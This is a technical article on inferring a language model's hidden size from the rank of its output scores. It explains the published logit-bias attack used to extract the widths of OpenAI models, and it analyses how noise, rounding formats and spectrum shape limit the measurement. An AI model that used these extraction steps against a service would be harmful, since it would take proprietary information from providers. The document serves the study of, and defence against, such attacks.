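# How numerical precision, nondeterminism and output-layer design limit what the rank of a language model's logits reveals

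## How do a model's output scores reveal its hidden size?

A large language model reads text and scores every possible next piece of it. Companies that sell access to such models usually keep the architecture secret, including the hidden size, which is the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its scores. Two research groups have shown that the hidden size can be worked out from these scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the hidden size of several commercial OpenAI models through the company's public interface. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed much the same method at about the same time.

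The method counts the dimensions spanned by a model's output scores. With exact numbers, and under mild conditions, this count equals the hidden size. Real services round their numbers, may answer the same query differently each time, and in some designs apply a further function to the scores. Any of these can make the count unclear or change it.

### From text to scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, and V is the length of that list. V is 32,000 for the LLaMA models that Meta released in 2023 and about 100,000 for GPT-4.

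A language model's neural network turns a prompt into a hidden state, a vector g with h entries, where h is the hidden size. In the LLaMA family, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, far below the vocabulary size V, and the method depends on that difference.

The output layer then has to turn h numbers into V scores. It does so with the output matrix W, which has one row per token and h columns:

z = Wg

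Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score of one token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking logarithms gives the log-probability of token i:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − c, where c = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The constant c is the same for every token but changes from prompt to prompt. Commercial services that return scores give log-probabilities instead of logits, so the analysis has to account for c.

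Finlayson and colleagues picture the geometry with a toy model that has three tokens and a hidden state of just one number. Suppose its output matrix is the single column (3, 2, 1). Three prompts that happen to produce the hidden states 1, 2 and −1 then give these outputs:

| Hidden state | Logits | Log-probabilities | Log-probabilities minus their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (−0.41, −1.41, −2.41) | (1, 0, −1) |
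| 2 | (6, 4, 2) | (−0.14, −2.14, −4.14) | (2, 0, −2) |
| −1 | (−3, −2, −1) | (−2.41, −1.41, −0.41) | (−1, 0, 1) |

Every logit vector this model produces is a multiple of (3, 2, 1), so changing the prompt can only move the output along one line in the three-dimensional space of conceivable scores. The set of all logit vectors that an output matrix can produce is the model's output subspace (Finlayson and colleagues call it the model's image). For a real model, this subspace has a few thousand dimensions and lies inside a space of perhaps a hundred thousand.

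### Why the rank cannot exceed the hidden size

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none can be made by scaling and adding the other chosen columns. The three logit vectors in the table form a matrix of rank 1 when placed side by side as columns.

Now take a real model and send it n different prompts. Put the n hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix H, which has h rows, and put the n logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, which has V rows. Each logit vector is W times its hidden state, so

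Q = WH

Each column of Q is therefore a weighted sum of the h columns of W, with the entries of one hidden state as the weights. Such sums span at most h dimensions, so rank(Q) ≤ h regardless of the number of prompts or the size of the vocabulary.

The hidden size h is only an upper limit on Q's rank, but the measurement needs the two to be equal. According to Carlini and colleagues, they are equal if W and H both have rank h. When H has rank h, combinations of the collected hidden states reach every vector of length h, so combinations of Q's columns reach everything that W can produce. When W also has rank h, those outputs span exactly h dimensions. The condition on H also sets the minimum amount of data, because a matrix with fewer than h columns cannot have rank h.

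W would fail its condition only if one of its columns were a combination of the others, and H would fail only if the hidden states for all the prompts had no component in some direction. Carlini and colleagues consider both failures very unlikely in a trained model. Many models apply LayerNorm just before the output matrix, which starts by subtracting the mean of the hidden state's entries and so removes one dimension from the hidden states. But all the models with LayerNorm in their survey then add a learned constant vector, which restores that dimension. Among the models they tested, the only clear mismatch was GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with a hidden size of 768, which gave a reading of 757.

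A deficient W or H can only make the model look narrower than it is, so an exact rank of r still proves that h is at least r. Errors in the data have the opposite effect because they add dimensions.

### The shared constant

If the data are log-probabilities, each column of Q has its own constant c subtracted from every entry, which is the same as subtracting a multiple of the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). The columns then lie in the span of the h columns of W and the all-ones vector, so the rank can rise to h + 1 but no higher. The extra dimension appears in the toy model, whose log-probability vectors are not multiples of one another and have rank 2.

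Centring removes it. For each prompt, one takes the mean of the log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary and subtracts it from each of them. If z̄ is the mean logit, the mean log-probability is z̄ − c, and

(zᵢ − c) − (z̄ − c) = zᵢ − z̄

so c drops out. What remains equals W̃g, where W̃ is the output matrix with each column's mean subtracted from that column. This is again a matrix with h columns times a hidden state, and the limit of h applies as before. In the toy model the centred vectors are all multiples of (1, 0, −1), and the rank is back to 1.

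Subtracting the log-probability of one fixed reference token from all the others works for the same reason, and Carlini and colleagues use this version when they collect data from a commercial service. If the output subspace contains the all-ones vector, both versions remove a genuine dimension along with c, and the count comes out at h − 1.

The logarithm is necessary because a standard rank calculation on raw probabilities would show no limit at h. The toy model's three probability vectors, for example, are roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) and (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), and their rank is 3, the maximum. Finlayson and colleagues prove that a model's probabilities also occupy a low-dimensional space, but only under special definitions of addition and scaling. Centring the log-probabilities allows ordinary arithmetic to be used instead.

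### Counting dimensions in imperfect data

In practice, we find the rank with the singular value decomposition. It splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a non-negative number, the singular value, which measures how much of the data lies along that direction. Singular values are usually listed from largest to smallest, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the rank is the number that are not zero. For the logits in the table, the singular values are about 9.17, 0 and 0, so the rank is 1.

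On a computer, small errors turn singular values that should be exactly zero into small positive numbers. Suppose that an error changes the toy model's second logit vector from (6, 4, 2) to (6, 4, 2.01). The first two vectors are no longer multiples of each other, so strictly speaking they have rank 2, but their singular values are about 8.37 and 0.004. The second value is far too small to count as a dimension on par with the first. A more sensible measure is the numerical rank, which is the number of singular values clearly above the error in the data. The small singular values that error alone produces form the noise floor, and the sharp drop between the last singular value due to the model and the first one due to error is the singular-value gap.

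Carlini and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They pick a number of prompts n that should exceed h, send n random prompts, collect the n output vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values. Then, for each position i, they compute

log σᵢ − log σᵢ₊₁

and report the i at which this difference is largest. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the rule picks the point where one singular value exceeds the next by the greatest factor. Using a ratio spares the analyst from choosing a threshold, and the result does not depend on the overall scale of the logits. On the other hand, the rule always returns some number, whether or not the data contain a real gap.

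Using too few prompts gives a meaningless answer. Carlini and colleagues demonstrate this on Pythia-1.4B, an openly released model with a hidden size of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value is substantial, so there is no drop to identify. Beyond 2,048 prompts, the number of substantial values stops growing. Checking for this levelling-off can show whether a sample was too small. Finlayson and colleagues use it to decide when to stop, adding prompts until the rank is 100 less than the number of prompts, though they also say that collecting about 1,000 more outputs than the hidden size is enough.

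The vectors do not need to cover the whole vocabulary either. Dropping rows of Q leaves the rank unchanged as long as more than h tokens remain, unless the remaining rows of W happen to have lower rank, which is unlikely. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, tracking the same 5,000 tokens across all prompts would cut the data by a factor of twenty.

### Results on open and commercial models

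Carlini and colleagues tried the procedure on six open models, whose true sizes anyone can look up. GPT-2 Small aside, the readings were these:

| Model | Number format | True hidden size | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 32-bit | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16-bit | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 16-bit | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

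Finlayson and colleagues tested smaller Pythia models, with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024, using single-token prompts. For every model, the singular values dropped exactly at the position equal to the hidden size.

These are friendly conditions. Researchers who run a model themselves can read off a single-pass vector, that is, a full vector of scores from one run of the model. Commercial services never offered that. When Carlini and colleagues began, OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. It also let the user add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens before the softmax, and this was enough. Take the most likely token r as the reference, and add a large bias B to four other tokens, so that all five appear in the answer. If y denotes a returned log-probability, then for each of the four tokens

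zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

Each call reveals four logits relative to the reference. Repeating the call with four new tokens each time covers a vocabulary of V tokens in V/4 calls per prompt, or 25,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000. The result is an assembled vector, a full set of scores pieced together from separate calls on the same prompt. In a validation test, logits that Carlini and colleagues recovered this way agreed with the true ones to 23 bits on average, close to the full precision of a 32-bit number.

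The researchers then ran the attack on five OpenAI models. They found a hidden size of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but withheld those sizes at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly correct.

That confirmation is the best evidence that the method works on a deployed model, because the sizes were not public and outsiders could not have checked them. The researchers tested every production model for which they could get permission in advance, so the five successes were not picked from a longer list. Still, all five models came from one company, and all were in service on 1 January 2024. Finlayson and colleagues measured another version of gpt-3.5-turbo without such a confirmation. They found a drop somewhere between 4,600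 and 4,650 and guessed that the true size was 4,096.

### Access then and now

The attack needs full score vectors or a way to assemble them. In 2024, the way to do this was with a logit bias, preferably together with log-probabilities. A service that hides log-probabilities but accepts a bias still reveals the logits, because a user can search for the bias at which a token becomes the model's top choice. Carlini and colleagues reduced this search to 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method above. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers full outputs without a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack to the affected companies before publishing, and report that OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

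OpenAI still documents both features that the assembly method needs. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists up to 20 log-probabilities per position and a logit bias between −100 and 100, with a warning that support differs between models. The page does not specify whether the returned log-probabilities reflect the bias, and the method fails if they do not. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the newest models support the log-probability options only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no log-probabilities. The feature may be unreliable even on models that have the setting. Users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that some earlier models returned server errors when asked for two or more alternatives per token.

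In July 2025, Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). The evidence that newer models stopped returning them comes from users. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer described requests to Gemini 3 and 3.1 that had worked until that day and then failed with a message that the model did not support the feature. J_Kvt, who later posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, was told that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models", but could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

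The commercial models behind the 2024 results are disappearing. Ada, babbage and babbage-002 were already deprecated when Carlini and colleagues published the models' hidden sizes. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of the two gpt-3.5-turbo versions Carlini and colleagues measured, on 28 September 2026, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version Finlayson and colleagues measured, on 23 October 2026. Anyone who runs an open model, by contrast, can read its logits directly.

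## How much noise can the singular-value gap survive?

When the collected scores contain errors, the data matrix becomes

Q = WH + E

where WH is the exact matrix from before and E holds the error in each score. The number of prompts is again n, and l is the number of tokens whose scores the analyst records.

Whether the drop after position h stays visible depends on the size of the errors, how they are arranged, and the size of the h-th singular value of WH, which measures the strength of the model's weakest direction.

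### How far errors can move a singular value

A standard theorem, Weyl's inequality, limits the damage. For every position i,

|σᵢ(Q) − σᵢ(WH)| ≤ σ₁(E)

so no singular value moves by more than the largest singular value of the error matrix. The three-token toy model gives a quick check. Changing one score from 2 to 2.01 produces an error matrix with a single non-zero entry, whose largest singular value is 0.01. The second singular value of the data rose from 0 to 0.004, which is within the limit.

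Since WH has rank h, its singular values after position h are zero, and in Q they can be no larger than σ₁(E). The h-th singular value of Q, meanwhile, is at least σₕ(WH) − σ₁(E). These two ranges cannot overlap if

σₕ(WH) > 2σ₁(E)

and a drop at position h is then certain, whatever the pattern of the errors. The condition is stricter than it usually needs to be. It allows for the worst case, in which the errors lower the last model value and raise the first noise value by the full amount at once.

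To use the condition, we need the size of σ₁(E). Suppose that the errors are independent of one another, average zero and have standard deviation s. Then

σ₁(E) ≈ s(√n + √l)

Each column of E has a length of about s√l, so if the columns were exactly perpendicular, every singular value of E would also be about s√l. Random columns are not quite perpendicular, which spreads the singular values over a band from about s(√l − √n) to s(√l + √n) when l is larger than n. The upper edge of this band is the top of the noise floor. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) gives the same edge in different notation.

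### A worked example

Suppose an analyst sends 8,192 prompts to a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and records the logits of 100,000 tokens for each prompt. The logits have a standard deviation of 2. If the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of s, the top of the noise floor is s(√8,192 + √100,000), or about 407s.

The squares of a matrix's singular values have the same sum as the squares of its entries, so the entries of WH determine the typical strength of the model's directions. Those entries have an average square of 4, so the total is 4 × 100,000 × 8,192, or about 3.3 billion. Dividing by the 4,096 directions gives 800,000, and the square root of that, about 894, is the typical strength.

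The smallest singular value matters more, and it depends on how evenly the model uses its directions. In the most favourable case, no direction is stronger than any other by design. We can represent this case by filling W and H with independent random numbers. The smallest singular value of such a matrix is about the standard deviation of its entries times the difference between the square roots of its two side lengths:

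- For H, with entries of standard deviation 1, it is √8,192 − √4,096, or about 26.5.
- For W, the entries need a standard deviation of 1/32 to give logits with a standard deviation of 2. The smallest singular value is (√100,000 − √4,096)/32, or about 7.9.

The smallest singular value of WH is at least the product of these two numbers, about 209. A fuller calculation gives a value closer to 250.

Weyl's inequality guarantees that the gap survives as long as 209 exceeds 2 × 407s, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. This holds when s is below about 0.26, roughly an eighth of the spread of the logits. If a model used its directions this evenly, hiding its width would take considerable noise. An error of 0.26 in one logit multiplies that token's odds by about 1.3, which could noticeably change the model's output.

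### Why more prompts help

The figure of 26.5 for H comes from using twice as many prompts as dimensions. When n is barely above h, √n − √h is close to zero. With 4,100 random hidden states in 4,096 dimensions, there is nearly always some direction in which they all have only small components, so the last singular value is tiny even though the rank is still 4,096. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of prompts.

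| Prompts | Smallest model singular value (at least) | Top of noise floor | Largest s that guarantees a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,100 | 0.25 | 380s | 0.0003 |
| 4,200 | 6.4 | 381s | 0.008 |
| 5,096 | 58 | 388s | 0.075 |
| 8,192 | 209 | 407s | 0.26 |
| 16,384 | 504 | 444s | 0.57 |
| 40,960 | 1,091 | 519s | 1.05 |

The third row matches the advice of Finlayson and colleagues to collect about 1,000 more outputs than the hidden size. That is more than enough for scores with errors in the fourth decimal place. With noisier data, doubling the number of prompts to 8,192, or going higher, makes the measurement much more reliable.

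Extra prompts help because they raise the model's singular values faster than the noise floor. The floor hardly rises at first, since √l is the larger part of √n + √l. Once n is far greater than l, extra prompts stop helping because the singular values and the floor both grow in proportion to √n. In this example, the ratio between the smallest model value and the top of the floor cannot exceed about 7.9/s by this estimate, however many prompts the analyst sends.

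Recording more tokens helps for the same reason, so tracking only a subset of the vocabulary leaves less room for error. With 5,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the smallest singular value of W falls from 7.9 to 0.21, and the largest error at which a gap is still guaranteed falls by a factor of fifteen, from 0.26 to 0.017.

### Weak directions disappear first

Trained models use their directions unevenly. To find out why they had measured GPT-2 Small's width as 757 instead of 768, Carlini and colleagues computed the singular values of the model's final hidden states for 10,000 queries. They found only 757 directions at the default precision but all 768 at 64-bit precision, where the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest. The model does use its full width, but it uses some directions so little that ordinary numerical error hides them.

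Uneven singular values narrow the gap because the smallest one falls closer to the noise. Suppose the logits in the worked example still have a standard deviation of 2, but their singular values fall off as 1/i, so that the second is half the first and the third is a third of it. The typical singular value remains 894, but the smallest drops from at least 209 to about 11. Weyl's inequality then guarantees a gap only for errors below 0.013, a twentieth of the earlier limit.

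With errors of 0.1, the top of the noise floor is at 41. If the model used its directions evenly, its smallest singular value would still be 209 or more. Under the 1/i pattern, only about 1,100 of the 4,096 model values exceed 41, and no visible gap separates the rest from the noise. Both models have the same width and the same overall spread of logits. The amount of noise the measurement can tolerate therefore depends on the strength of the weakest directions, which an outsider does not know in advance.

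Random-matrix theory describes how noise can hide a weak direction. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) studied what happens when a low-rank signal is added to a large random matrix. They proved that the signal changes the largest singular values only if its own singular values exceed a critical threshold.

For independent errors, Gavish and Donoho's formulas give a threshold of s(nl)^¼, or about 169s in the worked example. This is less than half of 407s because noise also enlarges the singular values of the directions it disturbs. Gavish and Donoho added noise to a 100-by-100 matrix with two nonzero singular values, 1.7 and 2.5. The noise floor ended at about 2, and the two signal values rose to about 2.3 and 2.9.

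The gap can therefore survive more noise than Weyl's inequality guarantees. In the evenly used version of the example, the critical threshold reaches 209 when s is about 1.2, while the inequality guarantees the gap only up to s = 0.26. The 1.2 figure is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes a few signal directions in a very large matrix, and here the model fills half of the available dimensions.

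An analyst can run more prompts to check for directions hidden by noise. Going from 8,192 to 32,768 prompts roughly doubles the singular value of a weak direction, while the top of the noise floor rises by only 22 per cent. If the estimated rank rises with more prompts, weak directions are probably emerging from the noise, and the earlier estimate was too low. A stable estimate is reassuring, but even weaker directions may remain hidden.

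### When errors are not independent

Weyl's inequality holds for any errors, but the estimate s(√n + √l) requires errors that are independent across tokens and prompts, similar in size and free of rare extreme values. Such errors spread over all directions, which keeps the largest singular value of the error matrix small. If the same amount of error fell along a single direction, that singular value would be s√(nl). In the worked example, this is about 28,600s, seventy times the estimate for independent errors.

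An error that is the same for every token of a prompt is harmless, because centring removes it along with the constant c.

Errors may also be concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose one of the 8,192 score vectors has errors ten times as large as the others. The error in that column has a length of about 3,160s, so it produces a singular value far above the floor of 407s. A few corrupted vectors can therefore add a few false dimensions to the count. Each false dimension comes from a single column, so an analyst can look for them by removing suspicious prompts and repeating the calculation.

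Errors that arise before the output layer cannot raise the rank of the logits above h. If the hidden state changes from g to g + δ, the logits become W(g + δ), which still lies in the output subspace however large δ is. Only errors that arise in or after the multiplication by W can move the logits outside that subspace.

Errors from rounding and from repeated calls are not fully independent. Rounding errors depend on the values being rounded, and errors in separate calls on the same prompt can be shared across many tokens. For both kinds of error, an estimate that assumes independence is a starting point that needs checking against the actual data.

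### Two experiments with added noise

The calculations predict that the ratio at the gap should fall in proportion to the noise, since the last model value stays put while the noise floor rises. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, a preprint by a single author, tested this on a small artificial model with a hidden size of 64 and logits of about unit size. Without noise, the singular values dropped by fourteen orders of magnitude at position 64. Khilar then added independent noise to the logits at five levels:

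| Standard deviation of noise | Ratio at the gap | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 24,800 | 64 |
| 0.001 | 2,490 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 248 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 64 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 64 |

The ratio falls almost exactly tenfold with each tenfold increase in noise, as predicted. At the highest level, the noise is as large as the logits, but the reading is still correct.

Singular values are sorted from largest to smallest, so the ratio between neighbours can never be below 1. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't explain this success, although Khilar treats it as the reason. The largest-ratio rule picks position 64 only if the ratio there is larger than every other ratio in the list. A ratio of 2.56 can easily be the largest if the model's directions are all about equally strong, because the other ratios are then close to 1.

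Khilar does not report the strengths of the toy model's directions, but they seem fairly even from the figures. At a noise level of 1, the weakest direction is about 2.5 times the noise floor. If the test used no more than 10,000 prompts and 10,000 tokens, the weakest direction had at least about 40 per cent of the typical strength. In the 1/i example, the corresponding figure is about 1 per cent. The experiment supports the predicted law, but we can probably learn little from it about how much noise a trained model's gap can survive.

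Khilar also measured the error in the recovered output matrix, ignoring a rotation that no outsider can determine. The error grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.000003 at the lowest level to 0.036 at the highest. The attack still found the correct number of dimensions at every noise level, but its estimate of their orientation became about 12,000 times worse.

This difference matters for the noise experiment in Carlini and colleagues. They considered noise as a defence a service could adopt, and added Gaussian noise to logits from GPT-2 and to those they had recovered from ada and babbage. The noise was fixed for each prompt, so a user could not remove it by repeating the query and averaging. For GPT-2, they compared the output matrix extracted from the noisy logits with the true one. For ada and babbage, they compared it with the matrix they had extracted without noise.

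The experiment uses trained models, but it measures the error in the recovered matrix and does not report the hidden size inferred at each noise level. That size can stay correct while the matrix gets much worse, so the results do not show how much noise would make it wrong. Carlini and colleagues also point out that more noise makes the service less useful. How much usefulness a provider would lose by hiding the width again depends on the weak directions. Under the 1/i pattern, a gap is no longer guaranteed once errors exceed about 0.013, and an error of that size changes a token's odds by little more than 1 per cent. Such noise might make the exact width uncertain while barely affecting users, though most of the model's directions would remain visible.

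### Where to put the cut-off

The largest-ratio rule can fail even when the gap is clearly visible, because the largest ratio may lie between two of the model's own singular values. Suppose 4,000 of the 4,096 directions in the worked example have singular values of at least 209, and the other 96 have singular values of 10. With errors of 0.01, the noise singular values reach only about 4, so the 96 weak directions are clearly above the noise. But the ratio is about 20 at position 4,000 and less than 3 at position 4,096, so the rule gives a width of 4,000 instead of 4,096.

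The alternative is to estimate the noise floor and count every singular value above it. In this example, a cut-off just above 4 gives the correct count of 4,096. Gavish and Donoho point out that looking for an "elbow" in a plot of singular values amounts to using such a cut-off, since the elbow sits at the top of the noise floor.

Gavish and Donoho recommend a somewhat higher threshold. If β is the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer side, and the noise level s is known, their threshold is s times the square root of the longer side times

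√(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)))

For a square matrix, this expression equals 4/√3, or about 2.31, while the noise floor ends at 2. In the worked example, the expression puts the threshold at about 492s instead of 407s.

Gavish and Donoho chose the extra margin to minimize the average error in reconstructing the clean matrix, not to count dimensions. A direction that barely rises above the noise is real, but its orientation is so badly distorted that including it makes the reconstruction worse. A count of dimensions should still include it, so a cut-off slightly above the noise floor is better for counting, provided that the estimate of the floor is reliable.

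When the noise level is unknown, as it often is, Gavish and Donoho set the threshold by multiplying the median singular value by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, about 1.57 in the worked example. This method relies on the signal having a small enough rank that the median comes from noise. Here the model accounts for 4,096 of the 8,192 singular values, so the median falls halfway between the smallest model value and the largest noise value. With fewer than 8,192 prompts, the median would itself be a model value, and the threshold would lie above it and discard some of the model's directions.

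One remedy is to collect many more than 2h prompts, and another is to estimate the noise from the smallest singular values instead. If the model's directions are strong and the errors are independent, the singular values after the gap behave like those of an error matrix with h fewer rows and h fewer columns. In the worked example, they should range from about 374s down to 246s, so dividing the smallest singular value of Q by 246 gives an estimate of s.

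The same calculation can also be used to check the assumptions. The largest noise singular value should be only about 1.5 times the smallest, so the noise should look nearly flat when the singular values are plotted in order. A long slope between the model's singular values and this flat section suggests that the errors are correlated or uneven, or that weak model directions are mixed in with the noise.

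A threshold can also fail, because it depends on the analyst's estimate of s. If that estimate is a third too low, the cut-off in the example falls from 407s to 271s, well inside the shelf, and the analyst counts thousands of noise values as dimensions. The largest-ratio rule is immune to this mistake, so it is worth using both methods. Agreement between them supports the reading, and if they disagree, the analyst should inspect the whole list of singular values.

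### Spectra that have no gap

Both methods assume a gap, but some matrices built from a language model's scores have none because of how the data is arranged. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies how the beginning of a text affects the model's predictions over many later positions. Its matrix has a row for each text opening, called a history, and a column for each pair of a continuation, called a future, and a token. Each entry is the token's centred log-probability after the history followed by the future.

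The limit of h does not apply to this matrix. The scores for any single future form a block of rank at most h, as explained earlier. But the matrix places the blocks for all the futures side by side, and the hidden state after one future need not determine the hidden state after another. With two futures the limit is 2h, and with thousands it exceeds the number of rows, so it no longer restricts the rank. The limit of h would return if the matrix held full score vectors for the same texts, with a separate column for each combination of history and future.

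Golowich and colleagues computed such matrices for five trained models with one to seven billion parameters, using up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. To keep the data manageable, they recorded only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The singular values fell approximately as a power law,

σᵢ ≈ C · i^(−α)

with α around 0.54 for OLMo-7b, an open model. The exponent stayed much the same when they reduced the matrix to a sixteenth of its size.

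A power law has no natural cut-off. With α = 0.54, the singular values at positions 4,096 and 4,097 differ by only about 0.01 per cent. The number of values above a noise floor therefore depends almost entirely on the noise, and halving the floor multiplies the count by about 3.6. Applied to an exact power law, the largest-ratio rule would return 1, because the ratio between neighbouring values is greatest for the first pair.

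When Golowich and colleagues call these matrices "low rank", they mean that a matrix of much lower rank approximates them well. How well depends on the exponent α. If α is above 0.5, a fixed number of directions reaches a given relative accuracy even as the matrix grows, but if α is below 0.5, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix. An untrained version of the smaller model OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.37, so the pattern in the trained models comes from training.

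The approximation improves slowly as its rank increases. In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured the average error for OLMo2-1b at ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell as a power law with an exponent of about −0.1. If that trend continued, halving the error would require roughly a thousand times the rank.

These results are compatible with the sharp drops in the single-token matrices of LLaMA and Pythia because they describe a different matrix, whose approximate rank depends on the chosen accuracy. To measure the hidden size, an analyst has to give each complete prompt its own column and record the same tokens for every prompt.

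## What do rounding and low-precision serving do to the gap?

Computers store each number in a limited number of bits, so every computed logit contains some rounding error. The effect on the singular-value gap depends on where the rounding happens. Rounding a model's weights, even to 4 bits, cannot add dimensions to the logits, but rounding the logits themselves creates a noise floor, which in one widely used format is high enough to hide weak directions.

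### Three number formats

A floating-point format stores a number as a sign, a power of two and a fraction called the mantissa. The power of two fixes the range in which the number lies, such as 16 to 32, and the mantissa picks a point within that range. A format with m mantissa bits has 2ᵐ evenly spaced points per range, so between 16 and 32 the spacing is 16/2ᵐ. Language models mostly use three formats:

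- float32 has 23 mantissa bits and a spacing of about 0.000002.
- float16 has 10 mantissa bits and a spacing of about 0.0156.
- bfloat16 has 7 mantissa bits and a spacing of 0.125.

A logit of 20.3 becomes roughly 20.297 in float16 and 20.25 in bfloat16. The spacing between representable values doubles at each higher power of two, so both formats are much finer near 1, but they are still coarse compared with float32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which float32 stores to within 0.00000005 and both 16-bit formats store as exactly 1.

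Bfloat16 uses its remaining bits to cover the same range as float32, whereas float16 stops at 65,504, and some models produce values beyond that limit. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Google's Gemma-3-4B in float16, and the hidden states overflowed, so every logit came out as "not a number". A provider may therefore have to choose bfloat16 despite its coarser steps.

Khatri also measured the effect of bfloat16 having three fewer mantissa bits than float16. He ran the same prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, changing only how many were processed together. The hidden states shifted by about 1 per cent in bfloat16, nearly eight times as much as in float16. This is close to the expected ratio, since three fewer bits make rounding errors 2³ = 8 times as large.

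### The noise floor of each format

Suppose that a server rounds each logit to the nearest multiple of d. The error lies between −d/2 and d/2. If every value in that interval is equally likely, the average squared error is d²/12, and the standard deviation is

s = d/√12

Rounding is deterministic, so the same logit always gives the same error. But when the logits vary over many rounding steps, a logit's position within its step is only weakly related to its size or to the other logits. In the worked example, with 8,192 prompts, 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the logits have a standard deviation of 2, which is sixteen bfloat16 steps. It is therefore a reasonable approximation to treat the errors as independent, and the earlier estimate puts the top of the noise floor at 407s.

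The table assumes that the numbers lie between 16 and 32 when the server rounds them. It includes two services that return a fixed number of decimals. The last column gives the critical threshold from random-matrix theory, about 169s, below which a direction cannot be distinguished from noise.

| Rounding | Spacing d | Typical error s | Top of noise floor | Weakest direction that can emerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
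| float32 | 0.000002 | 0.0000006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Four decimals | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Two decimals | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| float16 | 0.0156 | 0.0045 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 14.7 | 6.1 |

If a model uses all its directions evenly, the gap remains after rounding to any of these formats. The model's smallest singular value is at least 209, and Weyl's inequality requires only 29 to guarantee a gap even in bfloat16.

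Now suppose that one direction is 100 times weaker, with a singular value of about 2.1. In float32 or with four decimals, it is still far above the noise. With two decimals, the noise raises it to about 2.3, roughly twice the noise floor. In float16 it should appear at about 2.6, against a floor of 1.8, so an analyst could just distinguish it from the noise. In bfloat16 it disappears into the noise, and the analyst counts 4,095 directions.

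Many weak directions blur the gap more than one does. When the singular values fall off as 1/i, the smallest is about 11. Float16 still guarantees a gap, but in bfloat16 that smallest value would appear at about 16, barely above the floor at 14.7. Hundreds of slightly larger values would lie just above it, so no drop would mark the hidden size.

These calculated figures agree with the few available measurements. Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of four 16-bit models to within one dimension. All four are labelled float16, and no model in their list is labelled bfloat16.

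### Large numbers get large errors

Rounding to a fixed number of decimals gives every score an error of about the same size, but in a floating-point format the error grows with the score's magnitude. Near a log-probability of −0.1, which corresponds to a 90 per cent chance, bfloat16 values are 0.0005 apart. The spacing is 0.016 at −3, a 5 per cent chance, and 0.125 at −20, a chance of about two in a billion. If a service rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, the least likely tokens therefore have the largest rounding errors. These tokens also make up most of the data, since only a handful of the 100,000 tokens are plausible after any given prompt.

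An analyst can partly correct for uneven noise by centring the scores and then dividing each token's scores by their typical rounding error, so that the noisiest tokens no longer dominate the noise floor. The division leaves the rank unchanged because it multiplies all of a token's scores by the same non-zero number, which only rescales that token's row of the output matrix.

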